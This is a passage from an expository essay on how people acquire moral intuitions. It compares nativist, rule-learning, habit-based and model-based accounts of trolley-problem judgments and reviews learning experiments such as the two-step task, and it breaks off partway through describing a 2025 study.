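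Lopez summarizes the moral version of the argument. To judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, people have to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. People's answers to the trolley cases suggest that they do this, though hardly anyone teaches children to do it. Mikhail concludes that an inborn faculty supplies the rules, or at least most of what a child needs to acquire them.

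If the faculty is inborn, people everywhere should draw the same distinctions, and the 42-country survey suggests that they largely do. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated Greene's experiments on personal force in 45 countries. People in every cultural region were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required muscular force. In Greene's original results, force mattered only when the plan required the victim's death. Bago and colleagues found that force and intention combined in a similar way in Western countries, but their evidence from elsewhere was inconclusive.

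Railton's point that similar lives can teach similar intuitions applies here too. Lopez points out that adults will probably scold a child more harshly for taking a playmate's cookie than for not sharing his own. If that is true of parents in general, children in every country have evidence for a distinction between doing and allowing. Recordings of what children actually hear are better evidence. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded conversations in which parents rarely gave explicit moral instruction and, when they did, mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!" For Nichols this is close to ideal evidence, since "don't" usually refers to something the child is doing, though a nativist can take it as proof of how little children have to go on.

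The nativists have a stronger reply, which is that the size principle helps a learner choose between a narrow rule and a wide one only if the learner already has both in mind. That requires the concepts of agent, cause, intention and wrongness, and Nichols doesn't explain where those come from. Real morality is also far more intricate than a rule about ribbons, since it includes excuses such as self-defense and provocation, and duties such as not taking unreasonable risks. Both sides accept that statistical learning could produce some moral distinctions, but they disagree about whether children acquire them that way, and the experiments so far have tested only very simple rules.

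In a related point about wide rules, May observes that people commonly wrong one another by omission or as a side effect, as when they leave debts unpaid, emails unanswered and dishes unwashed, or forget a birthday. Nichols can reply that children hear complaints about these wrongs too and widen the relevant rules to cover them. But then his theory predicts that scope will differ from rule to rule, depending on what adults complain about, and someone would have to check whether people's judgments follow the complaints that closely.

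### Learning how much other people count

Children also have to learn how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and societies disagree about this. Some consider it corrupt to hire one's brother over a stranger, and others consider it a strong obligation. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a model of how children could learn their own society's view by watching what people do.

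In the model, each adult has six weights: for herself, her kin, her own group, people in general, people with whom she has a reciprocal relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. The value she places on a person is the sum of the weights for every relationship they share. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.3 to herself, 0.4 to kin, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to people in general. A cousin from her own group is worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 to her, a stranger from her group 0.3, and an outsider 0.1. If she can give the same benefit either to her cousin or to two strangers from her group, she will lean toward the cousin, because the strangers are worth only 0.6 together. She will lean toward the strangers if there are three of them, because their total is then 0.9.

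The child uses Bayesian inference to work backward from such choices to the weights. The inference is *hierarchical*, meaning that the child estimates each person's weights and the average weights of that person's group at the same time. An aunt's choices therefore also give the child evidence about the neighbors' weights. Because the weights belong to relationships rather than individuals, the child can predict how the aunt will treat a cousin the child has never met.

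Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 choices, all different and most made by relatives and members of its own group. It soon estimated those people's weights well but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. It also worked out quickly who belonged to the cooperative community, and more slowly, with more mistakes, which pairs had a reciprocal relationship. The simulation shows that a learner could get this far from indirect evidence, but not whether children do. The learner also began with substantial knowledge, since the six kinds of relationship were built in and it knew who was related to whom. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, have since applied a similar approach to people's judgments about what autonomous vehicles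 should do.

Children can know what other people value without sharing those values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that children come to share them in two ways. In *external alignment*, children move their own weights toward those of the people they care about. In *internal alignment*, they adjust their weights to fit their own feelings about particular people. For example, a boy who has learned to care little about outsiders may become fond of one of them. His weights then no longer match his feelings, and he can resolve the mismatch by giving outsiders in general more weight.

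### When the examples teach a bad rule

May objects to Nichols that a child can reason well from examples and still learn a bad rule. The child's evidence consists mainly of what parents or society call a violation, and that may be a poor guide to ethics. For example, a girl who grows up where only men can vote sees officials turn women away and let men in. She correctly infers that the ban applies to women, but she can't learn from this whether the ban is just.

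*Learning social rules* suggests that learners also need to ask what a rule is for. Someone who has memorized the formula for the area of a parallelogram can apply it, but someone who sees that it works by turning the parallelogram into a rectangle can also tell where else the idea is useful. Similarly, a person who asks why anyone should have the right to vote will have trouble finding a purpose that applies to men but not to women. The post ends by asking whether most deontological rules could survive such questioning. Nichols has an answer for some of them. According to May, he thinks rules about acts serve human aims well because they are easy to follow and enforce.

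Adults, at least, don't automatically apply a rule they have just learned. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* describes two experiments in which participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group was represented by a picture of a die with small human figures inside the spots. In the first experiment, both groups always had the same number of people, and feedback taught participants an arbitrary rule, such as saving the group on the die with fewer spots. They learned the rule within 30 trials and kept using it when the feedback stopped. In the second experiment, when the rule favored the group with fewer people, participants preferred to save the larger group. But a rule about spots on dice is easy to give up, and a child who learns from everyone she loves that some people count for less has much less reason to question what she has learned.

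Statistical learning can correct such a rule if the child encounters different evidence, and Nichols thinks people can become more inclusive this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that external alignment, by contrast, tends to average out the weights within a society, so it can't explain how people come to value a group that hardly anyone valued before. They introduced internal alignment partly for that reason.

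May describes a change that fits internal alignment well. Over a few decades, Americans of nearly all ages, ethnicities and denominations became more accepting of gay people, so the change can't have come mainly from parents teaching a new generation different rules. He thinks a larger factor was people learning that a daughter, friend or co-worker they already loved or respected was gay. They then had to ask how they could respect that person's relationship but reject others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting all of them, without having been given new examples of what counts as a violation.

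## Whether habit explains the trolley judgments

Cushman and Crockett attribute much of the reluctance to push the man in Footbridge to a cached value that people learned from ordinary shoves. Railton thinks the reluctance comes from an implicit model of people and situations, and Nichols thinks it comes from a rule. Alisabeth Ayars made the most detailed criticism of the habit account in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016), where she argued that learned aversion can't be the whole explanation and that some of the account's predictions look doubtful.

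### Disliking an act and thinking it wrong

Ayars imagines a man, Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning. One day an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. Sam expected a pleasant half hour, so the prediction error is very large, and afterwards he may dread going into cafés. But he is unlikely to think that other people do wrong by drinking coffee there, or to feel guilty if he goes back. People can also dread an errand, or driving again after a crash, without thinking it immoral. The volunteers who recoiled from smacking a doll against a table presumably didn't think that was immoral either.

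Ayars rejects the objection that the doll is a special case because people can see that nobody gets hurt. She argues that if a satisfactory outcome were enough to cancel the aversion, saving five lives should cancel it in Footbridge. She concludes that a negative cached value can make people dislike an act, but they judge it wrong only if they also recognize that it breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against intentionally harming others. This would explain why muscular force mattered in Greene's experiments only when the plan required the man's death.

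The best reply is to accept the point and give habit a smaller role. Nichols had already proposed in 2002 that a rule feels distinctively moral when an emotion backs it up, and that emotion could be a learned aversion to pushing. But as Ayars points out, this combination loses one attraction of Cushman's theory, which required only a grasp of harm and a general learning mechanism. If people also need rules, someone has to explain where the rules come from.

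The rules could also explain the correlation between aversion to stage violence and condemnation of real harm. People who care a great deal about the rule against harming others may dislike acts that merely look like breaking it.

### Different childhoods, similar verdicts

If the aversion to pushing comes from experience, people with different experiences of pushing should judge Footbridge differently. Ayars doubts that they do. Boys fight more than girls in many cultures and see more violence on screen, and poor people encounter more violence than rich people, so if the habit account is right, males and poor people should condemn pushing more. But in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, which reports experiments with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, also found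 men more willing. Ayars adds that children as young as three condemn pushing the man, which leaves little time for training. She also finds it hard to believe that a child who had never seen violence would think it fine to push him, though nobody had tested this.

These findings may not be a problem, because a cached value is a running average and levels off with repetition. Suppose every push ends equally badly and the learning rate is 0.3. A value that starts at zero then gets 66 percent of the way to its final level after three pushes, and 97 percent after ten. A boy who has pushed people a thousand times should therefore feel much the same about it as a girl who has pushed people ten times. If many of his pushes were play and ended in laughter, his aversion should be weaker than hers, and researchers did find a difference in that direction. Ayars considers a similar reply herself, that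 a few experiences no child can avoid might be enough.

The reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any pattern of group differences now fits. Researchers would have to find out how people's own shoves had ended, not just how many there were. People also agree less about pushing than Ayars supposed. She cites research in which about 90 percent of people rejected it, but only about half did in the later 42-country survey.

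Cushman's theory also predicts that people will condemn typical ways of hurting someone more than unusual ones. Hardly anyone has pushed a person with a long pole, yet Greene's participants objected to the pole as much as to bare hands. Cushman's own example, pushing the man with one's buttocks, is a poor test because it is funny. Ayars suggests a case in which the man is standing so close to the edge that the lightest nudge would topple him. Nudges between friends rarely hurt anyone, so a nudge should have a less negative value than a violent shove, but nudging him to his death doesn't seem any better.

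Cushman can answer that the value belongs to a broader category, such as pushing people by any means, including with a nudge or a pole. But the broader the category, the less the theory predicts about which harms people will find worst. The earlier finding about typical harms was about people's bodily reactions, not their moral judgments.

### Intended and foreseen harm

Cushman argued that people condemn harm more when it is a means because the subgoal "harm a person" has a worse history than "divert the trolley". Ayars objects that this is the wrong comparison, because the bystander in Switch also knows that someone will die. Cushman needs to show that people have learned to assign a worse value to harming someone as a goal than to doing something they know will harm someone.

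He could do this by showing that cached values attach to goals but not to foreseen side effects. In experiments that Cushman and Adam Morris published in 2015, participants chose between numbers, and two of the numbers, such as 1 and 3, usually led to the same blue stage of the game. Occasionally, choosing 1 led to a green stage with a high reward instead. On the next round, participants were more likely to choose 3, although the reward had nothing to do with blue. They apparently credited the reward to choosing to get to blue. This is good evidence that habits can attach to something as abstract as a goal. But participants also foresaw that they would probably reach blue, so the experiments can't show whether the goal or the foresight mattered.

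Ayars thinks that a learner who distinguished intended from foreseen harm would learn badly. For example, someone who has been burned after deliberately touching a fire should also hesitate to reach into one for food.

Alternatively, intended harm might have worse results. The victim's injury is the same by definition, so the difference would have to come mainly from punishment. People excuse some foreseen harms, but only if the aim is good, the harm is unavoidable and the benefit is large enough. Everyday cases rarely meet these conditions. For example, a child who grabs something from a crowded shelf, knowing that other things will fall and break, gets scolded.

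Cushman could reply that side effects are less certain in everyday life than in thought experiments. A child who wants to hurt someone will usually keep trying until they succeed, while a child who runs through a crowded room knows only that they might knock somebody over. Choosing to harm would then have led to worse results, on average, than risking harm. Nobody knows whether the difference is large enough. Crockett's theory largely avoids the problem, as Ayars acknowledges, because it explains the effect of intention by pruning.

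### Why the intuition doesn't fade

Railton's main objection is that if the intuition were a habit, one might expect it to have weakened. He would eventually stop flipping the switch on his cellar stairs if the light never came on. But philosophers and psychologists have been thinking about trolley cases for years, and most of them still feel that pushing is much worse than pulling the lever, even if they struggle to say why.

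The analogy is imperfect because thinking about Footbridge provides no real feedback. The philosopher never pushes anyone or sees the five workers saved, while shoving people in real life continues to have bad results. If Crockett is right that people can retrain habits in imagination, long reflection might weaken the aversion somewhat, but every imagined push also ends with a man's death. The persistence of the aversion is therefore only weak evidence against the habit explanation.

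The verdict against pushing can also change. In a recent class of Railton's students, 41 percent said that one should push the man, but by the end of a recent term 56 percent did. Arguments may have changed their minds without changing how pushing feels to them.

Railton contrasts Footbridge with a case in which opinion shifted faster. Most of his students (82 percent) wanted a self-driving car to swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill one person on a walkway, but only 38 percent wanted it to swerve if it would hit a wall and kill its rider. When asked later whose point of view they had taken, two thirds said they had imagined being in the car. After they saw this result, support for hitting the wall rose to 57 percent, and a week later it was 63 percent. Railton suggests that the difference faded because nobody had to think about a driver's psychology. A simpler explanation is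 that the students noticed they had been favoring themselves.

### Railton's classroom polls

In the standard cases, people mostly reject a sacrifice that requires muscular force and accept one that doesn't. Railton therefore looked for cases in which verdicts don't follow this pattern, and asked his students to vote on them.

In *Bus*, a suicide bomber runs toward the closing doors of a crowded bus as a passenger and a large man are getting off. If the passenger pushes the man onto the bomber, the man and the bomber will fall onto the sidewalk and die in the explosion, while the passenger will fall back inside and the doors will protect everyone on board. If the passenger just gets off, the large man will be safe, but the bomb will kill five people on the bus.

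In *Beckon*, a large man stands across the track from a bystander, and a signal box blocks his view of the trolley. If the bystander beckons, the man will step forward and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five workers.

In *Wave*, the bystander can wave the five workers off the track. A sixth worker will see the wave too, step onto the track and die.

Railton also asked whether students would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same if that person had done this, and which of the potential victims had felt closest to them in imagination. He doesn't report answers to these two questions for Loop.

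| Case | Should act | Would trust the person less | Would trust the person more | Felt closest to the single victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 90% | – | – | – |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| Switch | 85% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| Bus | 70% | 20% | 41% | 17% |
| Beckon | 42% | 79% | 0% | 65% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 78% | 0% | 58% |

Most students accepted a violent push in Bus and rejected a friendly gesture in Beckon, so force alone doesn't explain their answers. Railton thinks that people who hear such a story quickly simulate the act from several points of view, including how it would feel, how it would look to others and how one would defend it afterwards. They also sense what kind of person could bring themselves to do it. Beckoning someone to his death exploits his trust and takes surprising coldness. In Wave, the bystander relies on the five workers to respond, not on the one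 who dies. In Bus, everyone in the city is under threat, including the person who pushes, so the push can feel like group self-defense. Railton cites a 2014 study by Lucas and Livingston that fits this reading. Participants who had been made to feel more socially connected were more willing to push in cases like Footbridge.

The students' distrust doesn't simply reflect their verdicts. If the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of the class thought one should push the man but would trust a friend less for doing it.

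The design is weak, and Railton says that his polls are no substitute for experiments. Each figure comes from 30 to 45 students in his ethics classes, about a quarter of them women. The students saw a bar graph of the results after each vote and sometimes judged several cases in one session, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. The cases also differ in many ways at once. The majority against beckoning was about 22 students to 16, which could easily be chance. The 45-percentage-point difference between Beckon and Wave is too large for chance to explain easily, but it needs a proper replication before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

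The habit account can explain some of these results. The man's death is part of the plan in Beckon and a side effect in Wave, so Cushman's explanation of intention accounts for the difference. Children also get into trouble for tricking people, so luring someone into danger could have a bad cached value of its own. Loop is harder to explain this way, because the plan there also requires the worker's death, yet 90 percent of the students accepted it.

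Greene replies that the push in Bus may trigger much the same negative reaction as the push in Footbridge, but that people override it more easily because of the context. He says he would still feel better about letting the man fall than about pushing him. Researchers could test this by measuring whether people's blood vessels narrow as much in response to Bus as to Footbridge. If they do, the aversion is there and something else outweighs it.

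Greene also concedes that some moral intuitions may be model-based, since rats navigate by a mental map without anything like conscious reasoning. He doesn't think this would make the intuitions much more flexible. If the grammar of English changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong to English speakers, whether their sense of grammar came from habit or from an unconscious model.

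### What a willingness to push says about someone

If students distrust people who push, several studies Railton cites suggest that they have reason to. People who say they would push tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy and lower on measures of altruism and empathic concern. Duke and Bègue found in 2015 that people with higher blood alcohol gave this answer more often. These are correlations across many people, so they are weak evidence about any one person, who may have thought hard about the case and decided that five lives matter more.

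The studies also don't support Railton's explanation over habit, because Blair's account of distress cues also predicts that people with psychopathic traits will be more willing to push. A 2013 study by Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum is better evidence for Railton. In it, the personality that people attributed to someone statistically accounted for part of how they judged that person's decision to sacrifice another. But people may also think badly of someone's character because they already dislike the act.

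Railton finds further support in brain imaging. Cases like Footbridge produce more activity than cases like Switch in the *default mode network*, a set of brain areas that people use to imagine situations and other minds. Amit and Greene found in 2012 that people were more willing to accept the sacrifice when another task interfered with visualizing. Both results suggest that people simulate the push, but they don't show what makes the simulated push feel bad. The feeling could still come from a cached value, since a vivid image of pushing someone should trigger one.

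Studies of patients with damage to the hippocampus have produced conflicting results. The hippocampus helps people construct imagined scenes, so damage to it should impair the kind of simulation Railton describes and make pushing seem more acceptable. In 2016 Cornelia McCormick and colleagues found instead that such patients refused to sacrifice one person much more often than healthy people did. But that same year Carl Craver and colleagues found that people with similar damage made fairly normal judgments.

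### Whether refusing is the intuitive answer

All these explanations assume that the refusal to push is an intuition. Greene's dual-process theory combined the claim that deontological judgments, such as this refusal, come from automatic processing with the claim that consequentialist judgments come from controlled processing. *On the Wrong Track* points out that either claim could be true without the other.

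In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested whether people reach the consequentialist answer by correcting an initial refusal. Participants in their four studies answered each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while doing a memory task, and then with as much time as they wanted to reconsider. If people were correcting a refusal, their two answers should differ. In most cases, those who ended with a consequentialist answer had already given it the first time. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can have two competing intuitions, and that the stronger one usually determines their answer.

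In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys extends this criticism to theories of logical reasoning and cooperation that also assume fast thinking cannot produce certain answers. Greene has since accepted that consequentialist answers may be no slower than deontological ones, but still holds that different processes produce the two kinds of answer.

This finding is less of a problem for Cushman's account than for Greene's early account. A model-based judgment can come to mind as fast as a habitual one in a trolley case because the decision tree is so small.

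Experiments that push people toward intuition only slightly support the idea that intuition favors refusing. *Intuitive deontology?* (2025) combined 731 results from 139 studies, and Rahal (2025), one of its authors, describes the overall effect as significant but small. Time pressure and mental load made no difference to judgments in the experiments in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In three other experiments, with 917 participants in total, people who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition, according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

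The choice of dilemmas may be part of the reason. In Footbridge, most people find the deontological answer immediately compelling, but when a small lie would save a life, few feel any pull toward the deontological answer of refusing to tell it. Kahane (2012) used brain imaging to compare dilemmas of both kinds and found that people had more difficulty with counterintuitive judgments, whether these were consequentialist or deontological.

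The Decision Process Scale, by Cheung and colleagues, measures how people say they reached a decision, separately from what they decided. Its 12 questions ask how much someone relied on rules, cost-benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation in a particular decision. In the main test, 380 people each judged two realistic dilemmas, such as whether a surgeon should give a donor heart to the older patient who is next on the waiting list or to a younger one with better chances.

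People who reported relying more on rules tended to report relying less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31), which would not be expected if following a rule were simply a matter of gut feeling. Reliance on rules was almost unrelated to deliberation (−0.03). Cost-benefit reasoning correlated with deliberation (0.68), as Greene would expect, but also with intuition (0.37). Reliance on rules and on cost-benefit reasoning strongly predicted which option people chose. Once the researchers took these two into account, intuition and deliberation did not improve the prediction.

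These are self-reports, and people may cite a rule because it sounds more respectable than a feeling. The participants had also just worked through a series of other dilemmas for a learning experiment. And a waiting list is an explicit rule, whereas people don't consult an explicit rule about pushing someone off a bridge. The results are evidence against equating rule-following with habit in general, which Cushman and Crockett don't do, but they are much weaker evidence about Footbridge.

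### What each account explains best

Habit is the best explanation when people know that an act is harmless and still recoil from it, as with the replica gun. It also explains why more people object to pushing a man than to dropping him through a trapdoor. Railton could say that pushing takes a more callous person, but that is true only if most people already find pushing more repellent, and a learned aversion could be why they do. The two accounts may therefore describe different steps, in which people first learn an aversion to violence from experience and then use it, along with much else, to judge what kind of person could act against it.

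Railton's model-based account better explains the judgments about Bus, and why some students would distrust a friend for doing what they themselves recommended. Neither account explains very well why Sam doesn't disapprove of people who drink coffee. Ayars's suggestion that people also need a rule seems right here, and Nichols has the most developed theory of how they might learn one.

All this evidence comes from people who already had these intuitions. To show that rewards and punishments produce them, researchers would have to change what people experience and see whether their judgments change as a result.

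## What learning experiments show about avoiding harm and following rules

Because researchers can't rerun a childhood with different rewards and punishments, they have given adults new choices with new consequences and observed what they learn. These experiments can show whether people learn to avoid harm more by habit or by planning, and whether good and bad outcomes change how much people rely on moral rules, though they can't reconstruct the history of shoves and scoldings that Ayars's objections concern.

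### The two-step task

Much of this research uses the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a town has two buses. The red bus usually goes to the market and the blue bus to the harbor, but on 30 percent of days each goes to the other's destination. One day a visitor takes the red bus, ends up at the harbor and has an excellent lunch. A model-free learner learns only that taking the red bus turned out well, so it takes that bus again. A model-based learner credits the lunch to the harbor and takes the blue bus next time.

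In the laboratory, people choose between two pictures instead of two buses. Each picture leads to one of two screens on about 70 percent of trials (a *common transition*) and to the other on about 30 percent (a *rare transition*). On that screen they get a good or a bad outcome, often after a second choice. The chance of a good outcome drifts, so people have to keep learning. Researchers check whether people repeat their first choice on the next trial.

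| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, good outcome | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, bad outcome | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, good outcome | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, bad outcome | Switches | Repeats |

Most people do some of both, so researchers estimate a weight, w, for each person:

value of a choice = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

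Suppose both buses and both destinations start with a value of 0.5, the lunch counts as 1, and the learning rate is 0.3. The model-free value of the red bus rises to 0.65, and the blue bus stays at 0.5. The model-based learner instead raises the value of the harbor to 0.65. The blue bus is then worth 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.605, and the red bus 0.545. A visitor with a w of 0.5 still favors the red bus, by about 0.60 to 0.55. He would need a w above 0.71 to prefer the blue one.

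### Sparing oneself and sparing a stranger

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the task in which the bad outcome was a moderately painful electric shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks of trials and for a stranger in others. At the end, the researchers gave each of them a tenth of their accumulated shocks. The analysis covered 36 participants, who each made 272 choices.

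People used both kinds of learning for both recipients, but the average weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when they were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. Because w measures only the balance between the two kinds, a lower value could mean weaker planning or stronger habit. A separate analysis of when people repeated their choices suggested stronger habit, since the model-free influence was larger for the stranger while the model-based influence was about the same.

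The difference arose after painful outcomes. People were more likely to abandon a choice that had led to a shock for the stranger than one that had led to a shock for themselves, even if a rare transition had caused the shock. After painless outcomes, they treated the two recipients alike. This counts against the idea that people made less effort for a stranger, since carelessness should have affected choices after both kinds of outcome. They also took as long to decide for the stranger as for themselves, and rated the stranger's shocks as unpleasant as their own.

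Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may avoid potentially harmful acts automatically because this is useful in social life. In this task, however, automatic avoidance made no difference to anyone's welfare. Simulated learners who relied purely on habit accumulated about as many shocks as those who relied on planning, and participants' choices led to no more shocks for the stranger than for themselves. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just hurt a stranger may feel bad about making the same choice again, whatever the odds of another shock, and that feeling need not come from a stored value.

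The brain scans fit the idea that moral learning draws on general-purpose processes. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors about pain equally for the participant and the stranger. But activity in part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the participant unexpectedly escaped one.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also looked for a connection with moral judgment. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means to helping several others. Those who rejected such harm more strongly also tended to be more model-free when learning to protect the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman's and Crockett's theories would predict. With 36 participants, however, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from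 0.05 to 0.62, so the true relation could be anything from negligible to strong.

Another exploratory result fits Cushman's theory less well. Participants judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If model-free learning attaches negative values to acts, the more model-free participants should have based their judgments more on how unpleasant the act was. Instead, people who switched more after hurting the stranger based their judgments more on the victim's suffering. Lockwood and colleagues point out that a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes, which might explain this result. But if model-free learning can accompany concern for either acts or outcomes, a correlation with either is weak evidence for the theory.

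### Planning and consequentialist judgment

If planning supports consequentialist judgments, people who plan more in the two-step task should be more inclined to make them. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four studies of 1,096 people in total, who had done a two-step task some months earlier. In two studies, participants had chosen spaceships to collect treasure from aliens. In the other two, they had chosen doors to rooms where pressing a button gave an imaginary person a shock, and had seen a photograph of a face showing a matching level of pain.

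Answers to ordinary dilemmas are hard to interpret because people may accept a sacrifice either because they care about the number of lives or because harming someone hardly bothers them. The researchers therefore used pairs of dilemmas. For example, one asks whether it is acceptable to experiment on animals to discover a life-saving drug. The other asks about the same experiments for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. From the answers, they calculated two scores:

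consequentialist inclination = share of harms rejected when little is at stake − share rejected when much is at stake

deontological inclination = share rejected when much is at stake / (1 − consequentialist inclination)

Suppose Anna rejects nine of ten harmful actions when little is at stake and five of ten when a lot is at stake. Her consequentialist score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her deontological score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. Ben rejects five of ten in both cases, so he scores 0 and 0.5. In the usual kind of dilemma, where a lot is at stake, both reject half of the harmful actions, even though Anna responds to what the harm achieves and Ben is just less averse to harm.

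Patil and colleagues combined the two-step results with questionnaires about thinking style and tests of reasoning. Overall, people who reasoned more had a stronger consequentialist inclination, but their deontological inclination was no weaker. The researchers describe the support from the two-step tasks as modest, and its strength depended on the version of the task.

This is some evidence that planning is linked to consequentialist judgment, but not that model-free learning produces the refusal to harm. If it did, people who plan less should have had a stronger deontological inclination, because w measures a balance and they are relatively more model-free. On average the researchers found no such relation, although the results varied considerably between measures. Lockwood and colleagues' correlation doesn't settle the matter, because their questionnaire didn't separate the deontological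 inclination from the consequentialist one. Some people who rejected instrumental harm may have been less concerned with how many people were helped, rather than more averse to hurting anyone.

### Learning which strategy to trust

These studies compare people who already differ, whereas Maier and colleagues ran four experiments, with 2,328 participants, that changed what people experienced. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and cost-benefit reasoning favored the other, such as whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals, or whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. The dilemmas drew on historical events, and after each decision, participants read about its outcome.

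For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option always turned out badly. For the other group, it was the other way around. In the first experiment, the share of people who chose the cost-benefit option changed as follows:

| What turned out well | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following rules | 55.7% | 44.3% |

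People could have learned this in more than one way. Suppose a woman tells a white lie about a friend's bad cooking, and the evening goes well. She might learn only about the act, and lie more readily about food. Or she might learn about the *strategy*, meaning her way of deciding, which would also make her readier to break other rules for the sake of a good result, perhaps even to buy those stolen records. Maier and colleagues propose that people learn about strategies. In their account, people judge how right a decision was, and the prediction error changes how much they rely on the strategy that produced it. Cushman had similarly suggested that consulting a rule could be a mental act with a cached value.

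Strategy learning can itself be model-free or model-based. A model-free learner stores one value for following rules and another for cost-benefit reasoning. A model-based learner estimates how likely each strategy is to succeed. For example, someone who starts with no opinion and sees cost-benefit reasoning succeed four times in a row might put its chance of succeeding again at 5 in 6.

To distinguish strategy learning from simpler learning, the researchers varied what "yes" meant. In some dilemmas it meant breaking a rule for a greater benefit, and in others it meant following the rule. Someone who had learned only that acting tends to turn out well, or badly, would therefore answer differently from someone who had learned about strategies. In the three experiments analyzed this way, strategy learning best described 86 to 93 percent of participants when cost-benefit reasoning led to good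 outcomes. When following rules led to good outcomes, strategy learning best described only 28 to 42 percent, and simpler learning best described most participants.

This difference seriously limits the theory. Maier and colleagues suggest that cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules, and each dilemma involved a different one. Someone who learns that honesty leads to good outcomes may not connect this with a rule against killing. If so, people learn to trust particular rules more easily than rules in general, which is also how Nichols describes children's learning.

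In the experiments with hostages and dice, which had 130 and 240 participants, the rule stayed the same throughout. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people whose rule was to save the group on the die with fewer spots followed it in 94 percent of the learning trials. People can evidently learn one rule quickly from feedback when it doesn't change.

Participants mostly dropped such a rule when it meant saving fewer people, but it still had some influence. When the larger group was on the die with fewer spots, people who had learned to save the group on the die with more spots saved the larger group 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people who had received no feedback. Individuals differed a great deal, and those who had learned the rule more consistently were less likely to save the larger group (a correlation of −0.63 among 40 people). So some people followed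 a pointless rule even when it meant saving fewer imaginary people. But participants were told only whether their answers were correct, and nobody asked them whether breaking the rule would be *wrong*, so they may have been trying to do well at a guessing game. Unlike Maier and colleagues, the researchers also didn't register their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

### From choices to convictions

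In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, the learning extended beyond the 13 dilemmas. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two charities. One promotes trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional medical research. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had led to good outcomes gave an average of £97.70 to the first charity, compared with £86.73 from people for whom following rules had led to good outcomes. The first group also agreed more with statements in favor of sacrificing some people for others.

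The evidence for an effect on donations is weaker than the evidence for an effect on choices. In the third experiment, the researchers couldn't detect an effect on donations across all 834 participants, but did among those who showed evidence of strategy learning. In the fourth, 727 people donated in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, about two hours later on average. The effect appeared again among strategy learners, the only group in which the researchers had planned to test for it. Because the second study seemed unrelated, it is unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenter. But the researchers could identify strategy learners only by their choices during the task, and these people also took the task more seriously, so the results can't show that the same feedback would have changed other people's donations.

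People's moral judgments changed less than their choices. Before each decision, participants rated how morally right the act would be, and these ratings changed clearly in only some of the experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants rated the act itself, regardless of its consequences. If so, people can learn that breaking a rule leads to good outcomes without judging it to be more right. This difference is important for a theory of moral intuition because intuitions are judgments rather than choices.

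In the second experiment, the feedback also had no detectable effect on how participants felt when they imagined harmless violent acts, such as firing a prop gun. Cushman had used these acts to look for aversions to acts themselves. But when participants estimated how new decisions would turn out, they expected better results from the strategy that had worked well for them. This suggests that their learning was mostly model-based. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have based these estimates on a general good or bad feeling about a strategy.

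### A two-step task with a moral dilemma

In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) used the two-step task to separate the two kinds of strategy learning. Their 130 participants played a railroad employee who has to direct a runaway wagon of explosives and dangerous germs. One track leads to a reservoir, where the wagon may infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2 percent of its victims. A colleague is working on the other track, which is closed. Rules against killing and against using closed tracks favor the reservoir, while cost-benefit reasoning favors the closed track because one death is better than an expected two.

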